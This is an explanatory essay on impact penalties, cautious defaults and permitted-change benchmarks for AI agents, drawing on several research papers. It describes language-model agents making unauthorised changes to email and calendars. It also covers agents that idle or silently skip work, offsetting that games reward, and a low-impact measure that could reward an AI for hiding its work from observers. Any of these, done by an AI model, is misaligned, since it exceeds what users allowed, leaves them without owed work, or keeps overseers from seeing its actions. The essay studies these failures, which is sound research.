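Nobody can list every state of an office's email system or calculate how much reward an agent could earn from each. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this by replacing the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple safety checks. If q_i(s, a) is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing, the penalty is

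Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times this penalty. After each action, the method replaces λ with

λ + η(ℓ − α)

where η is a step size, ℓ is the loss from the action (between 0 and 1) and α is the loss rate that the designer will tolerate. With a tolerated rate of 5% and a step size of 0.1, one full loss raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one loss.

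Overman and Bayati want to avoid a λ so high that the agent stops acting. Harmless deferrals also lower λ, so the agent gradually becomes free to act again. It is therefore less likely to get stuck than a robot that has learned to stand still. They report that the method substantially reduced ethical violations on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games, while preserving the agent's reward. An agent that always deferred would probably have lost much of that reward.

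The method guarantees a long-run loss rate of at most α, but only if sufficiently cautious behaviour is safe. If deferring itself caused losses at a rate above α, λ would keep rising and the agent would defer even more. The guarantee also covers only losses, so an agent that never did its task could satisfy it.

Another approach is to specify what the agent may change, which avoids measuring impact in general. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and a program checks for any others. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of those that met the user's goal. For example, a model might forward one of two emails with the same subject without asking which one the user meant.

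Some models made unauthorised changes much less often than others while meeting the goal about as often. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of them and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

Telling models to follow a confirmation policy had a more obvious drawback. In a smaller test on 115 tasks, it reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models but also lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. For a model that makes unauthorised changes in 15% of runs, a 60% reduction would avoid nine such runs in 100, while about 15 more tasks in 100 would go unfinished. The policy might therefore be worth using for messages to customers but not for private calendar entries.

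The benchmark also gives some credit for doing nothing. In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous and the right response is to ask before changing anything. The goal check passes automatically in these tasks, so an agent that never acted would pass it in 22% of all tasks and make no unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* addresses this by also reporting how often models ask for clarification they don't need.

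### Is doing nothing a good fallback?

The argument for making inaction the default is that it is hard to specify everything that could go wrong. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a very powerful AI could meet the goal of filtering spam by shutting down the internet. They measure the AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch it on, where they assume it would have very little impact. If the penalty for impact is too strong, people lose only the help they hoped for.

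In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also use a world without the agent as a reference point. They call an agent's performance detrimental if it leaves people worse off, by their own preferences, than they would be in that world. An agent that has no effect is therefore not detrimental. But their standard measures value, so improvements count in the agent's favour, whereas an impact penalty can lower the agent's score for improvements as well as damage.

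Never deploying an agent is also different from having it stop halfway through a job. A driverless car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, as Lindner and colleagues note. Under the stepwise baseline, letting go of the wheel incurs no penalty, while steering can incur a large one because it prevents the crash. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that an agent could conclude that letting go is the least disruptive choice. Even a car that keeps driving would misjudge harm. Krakovna and colleagues observe that on a winding road the default is always a crash, so the agent would incur no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

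A better default for a car would be to keep following the road. But someone has to design that default for each kind of task, and an impact penalty was appealing because it was supposed to work without task-specific knowledge.

Inaction can also be wrong when the agent did not cause the danger. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, using a grid where the agent can free a person trapped in a vat only by smashing the vat. In one layout, the vat stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no penalty smashed it and rescued the person in 98.7% of runs, but only because this was faster. With a side-effect penalty that treated smashing the vat only as damage, the agent rescued the person in 0.3% of runs. Adding an explicit reward for improving the person's situation raised the rate to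 99.8%.

An agent may also forgo less dramatic benefits. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. With a high λ, the AI closes the plant. With a lower one, it may choose a process that produces less waste but more poison, because the penalty doesn't depend on toxicity. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

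Armstrong and Levinstein accept that their approach may leave an AI unable to do anything useful, since even the news that it had acted could change the world. They suggest exempting a chosen output, such as a written message, from the penalty. The AI could then give useful advice while still being penalised for any other influence. The message could be dangerous, so people would have to judge it in some other way.

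### Wanted caution and unwanted idleness

An agent that does nothing under an impact penalty looks the same as one stuck in a degenerate minimum, and the formula gives no way to tell them apart. The difference is whether the designer would accept the result. A designer could reasonably put a strong impact penalty on a cleaning robot and none on a car, because someone else can clean the floor if the robot stays in its cupboard, but people may die if the car stops steering. In the off-switch test, the designer wants the agent to do nothing, much as refusal is the right response to some requests.

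The designer also has to be able to see that the agent has done nothing. If a cleaning robot never leaves its cupboard, its owner will soon notice and either lower λ or clean the floor themselves. Partial inaction is harder to spot. In SafeLife's removal task, the agent with a λ of 2 still did 53% of the work, compared with 76% without a penalty, and someone who saw only its results might think the levels were difficult. An office agent's inaction is also easy to miss if it silently skips an email instead of asking which one to forward.

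Offsetting is worse in this respect than doing nothing, because an agent that saves the vase and then lets it break still collects its full reward, and its score shows a completed task. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed measures could cause a similar problem, because it defines low impact as being hard to detect. The penalty depends on how much evidence an observer would need to tell whether anyone had switched the AI on. An AI that did nothing would score very well, and so would one that hid its work. To distinguish the two, the designer would need a record exempt from the penalty, such as a log of the AI's actions.
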